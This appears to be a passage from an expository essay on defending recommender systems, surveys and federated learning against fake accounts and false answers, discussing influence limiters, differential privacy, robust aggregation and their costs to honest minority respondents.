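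Some methods resist attacks on a single item. Archimbaud, Alfons and Wilms (2024), in *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data*, changed a form of matrix completion to give large errors less weight than squared error does. They then added fake profiles that gave one star to the most highly rated film in a well-known dataset. The number of fake profiles was 10% to 20% of the film's real ratings. The film's predicted ratings barely changed under the new method but fell under two standard ones. Without an attack, the new method was about as accurate as the better of those two in its ordinary form.

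This protection works partly because a one-star rating for a very popular film looks like an error, but someone who sincerely hates the film would give the same rating.

### Earning influence

A system can also make new raters prove themselves. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe an algorithm called the *influence limiter*, which works separately for each person who receives recommendations:

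1. Each new rater starts with a small allowance of c/n, where n is the number of fake accounts the designer wants to withstand and c is the total damage the designer will accept.
2. When a rater rates an item, the system records how much this changes the prediction for the recipient, and scales the change down so that the possible damage is no more than the rater's current allowance.
3. If the recipient later rates the item, the system checks whether the change made the prediction better or worse, and raises or lowers the allowance to match.

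Each account can do at most c/n more harm than the good it has already done, so n fake accounts can together cause a net damage of at most c. A rater who wants as much influence as possible also does best by rating honestly, because only accurate ratings raise an account's limit. Hao and Duan's accuracy weights for annotators have a similar effect, but they come with no limit on the damage a given number of fake accounts can do.

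Honest newcomers also have to earn their influence. Suppose c is 1 and n is 100, so that each rater starts with an allowance of 0.01, and that each accurate rating can earn as much as the rater stood to lose. The allowance can at most double with each rating, so it takes at least seven ratings to reach 1, or 14 if the designer wants to withstand 10,000 fake accounts. This is roughly why the information the algorithm discards from each honest rater grows only with the logarithm of n.

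Resnick and Sami prove that any system with the same protection must, in the worst case, discard an amount of information of order log(n/c) from every honest rater. The proof uses attackers who rate at random. Distinguishing a random guesser from someone who knows a little takes many ratings, so a system that restricts the first must also restrict the second. It also follows that a recommender can't withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts and still be useful.

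A logarithm grows slowly, so the loss is small for people who rate hundreds of items, but it could be almost total for someone who rates three. The algorithm also limits only net damage, so an attacker can build up an allowance on items they don't care about and use it on one they do. The recipient is still no worse off overall, apart from the initial c/n. Resnick and Sami also point out that the algorithm counts only the immediate effect of a rating, so a clever attacker might use one rating to distort later predictions.

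### Differential privacy as a limit on gains

Researchers developed *differential privacy* to stop published results from revealing what any one person answered. A procedure is ε-differentially private if changing one person's answer multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. Such a procedure has to be partly random.

In 2007, McSherry and Talwar pointed out in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* that the same property limits the incentive to lie. If a respondent's outcomes are scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), a lie can multiply their expected score by at most e^ε, so they can gain at most 1 − e^(−ε). When ε is 0.01, that is about 0.01. The limit holds whatever the respondent wants, even if they care about the preferences a model imputes to other people, provided the procedure also protects those estimates. The incentive results for medians and regressions needed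 much narrower assumptions about people's motives.

If k people change their answers together, their effects multiply and the limit becomes 1 − e^(−kε). With ε still at 0.01, ten people can gain up to 0.095 each and 100 people up to 0.63, so the limit offers little protection against large groups. One person with 100 fake accounts counts as 100 people. A smaller ε protects against larger groups, but it requires more randomness.

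The amount of randomness needed also depends on how much one answer can move the result. Allouah and colleagues note that a rule that caps each person's effect becomes differentially private if the designer adds random noise in proportion to the cap. In a full poll of the town, where one answer can move the mean by at most 0.1, the standard noise for an ε of 0.1 changes the budget by 1 on average. The lone respondent in the sample of ten can move the budget by 20, so the noise would have to average 200, twice the length of the scale. Differential privacy therefore requires little noise where respondents have little reason to lie anyway, but too much to be useful for the person with the most influence.

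*Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, 2010) addresses another weakness, which is that respondents have no real reason to be honest when no answer makes much difference to them, because lying hurts them as little as it helps. It uses the private procedure most of the time and occasionally a different one that leaves liars worse off. When respondents know their own values, the combination is strategyproof and requires no payments, and its loss compared with the best decision shrinks with the square root of the number of people. But it works only for objectives that no single answer can affect much, which rules out the bus budget when one person speaks for 200.

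### Honest minorities

All of these defences treat unusual answers as suspect, though some are sincere. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) gives an example without any attackers. Slightly more than half of the participants hold a value of 1 and the rest hold −1, so the true average is close to 0. The median and several other robust rules return 1, and almost half of the participants have no effect on the result.

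The problem is worst when one respondent represents many people. Suppose the town hall counts any budget answer above 50 as 50, and the nine respondents in the large district all answer below 50 and average 40.

| The lone respondent | Correct budget | Budget without the limit | Budget with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants 60, like their neighbours, and says so | 44 | 44 | 42 |
| Wants 40, like their neighbours, but says 100 | 40 | 52 | 42 |

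The limit reduces the average error as long as the chance of a lie is above one in six. This seems worthwhile for the town as a whole. But if the respondent is honest, the small district bears the entire loss, and the 199 neighbours who also want 60 never had a chance to say so. The town hall could raise the limit to 60, but a liar would also gain from that.

Malkani measured which hospitals lose influence when all of them are honest. In a heart-disease dataset from four hospitals, the Swiss hospital had only 30 training patients and the most unusual data. Under the ordinary robust rules, it had between 49% and 66% of an equal share of influence. When Malkani weighted the median by number of patients, the Swiss hospital's influence fell to zero, and accuracy at the worst-served hospital was 58.8%, compared with 63.0% under a weighted average.

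However, the robust rules didn't always discount the smallest hospital. In a dataset of skin images, the largest centre was the most unusual. The median cut its influence by about half, and overall accuracy fell from 49.6% to 44.3%. One rule, which shortens extreme contributions instead of discarding them, reduced accuracy very little in any of the three datasets when everyone was honest. The loss of accuracy therefore depends heavily on the method, although three groups of four to six hospitals are a small sample to generalize from.

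The 2020 paper's own remedy is *bucketing*, which averages the answers in small random groups and then applies the robust rule to the averages. In the example with values of 1 and −1, about half of all random pairs average 0, so the median is almost certainly 0. But one false answer now spoils a whole pair, so the rule withstands only about half as many false answers. The method also needs many participants. Malkani notes that it is impossible with four hospitals, and it can't help a group with only one respondent.

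### What better evidence costs

The town hall can reduce the conflict between robustness and fairness by collecting better data, most directly by sampling more people from groups with few respondents. With nine respondents in the small district instead of one, the district's median could withstand four false answers, and a sincere wish for 60 would no longer look odd if most of the nine shared it. At McFadden's figure of $75 per juror, the eight extra people would cost $600. A national survey with 200 such groups would need 1,600 extra interviews, or $120,000. Some groups are also very hard to reach, which is how the Daybreak poll came to depend on one young man.

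Random invitations make it harder for a group to flood a question, as in the Community Notes filter, but a town or website that relies on them gives up most of what volunteers would have told it. Archimbaud and colleagues compared ratings from 2,361 Yahoo! Music users who had rated both songs they chose and ten songs assigned at random. There were less than a third as many random ratings, but every method tested predicted them more accurately. Ratings of self-chosen songs clustered at one and five stars, while randomly assigned songs rarely received high marks. Random invitations lose much of this advantage if only people with strong opinions accept them.

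Identity checks reduce the number of fake accounts a system has to withstand, so it can trust honest newcomers sooner, but they don't stop real people from lying. Yan and Van Roy warn that asking for, say, a credit card number would intrude on privacy and drive people away from sites that don't otherwise handle payments. Checks can also exclude people without the right documents, who may belong to the groups already missing from the sample.

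Finally, the town hall can publish how uncertain each estimate is. Yan and Van Roy suggest that recommender systems show users how certain each recommendation is. If individual budgets within the small district have a standard deviation of 15, a single answer of 60 puts the district's average between about 31 and 89. Publishing this range costs little money, but it makes the estimate less useful for a decision, and officials may take it as a reason to ignore the district. The range also covers only chance in who was sampled, since no formula based on one answer can show whether that answer was honest. And anyone who wants to manipulate the next survey can use the published ranges to find where a single answer has the most influence.
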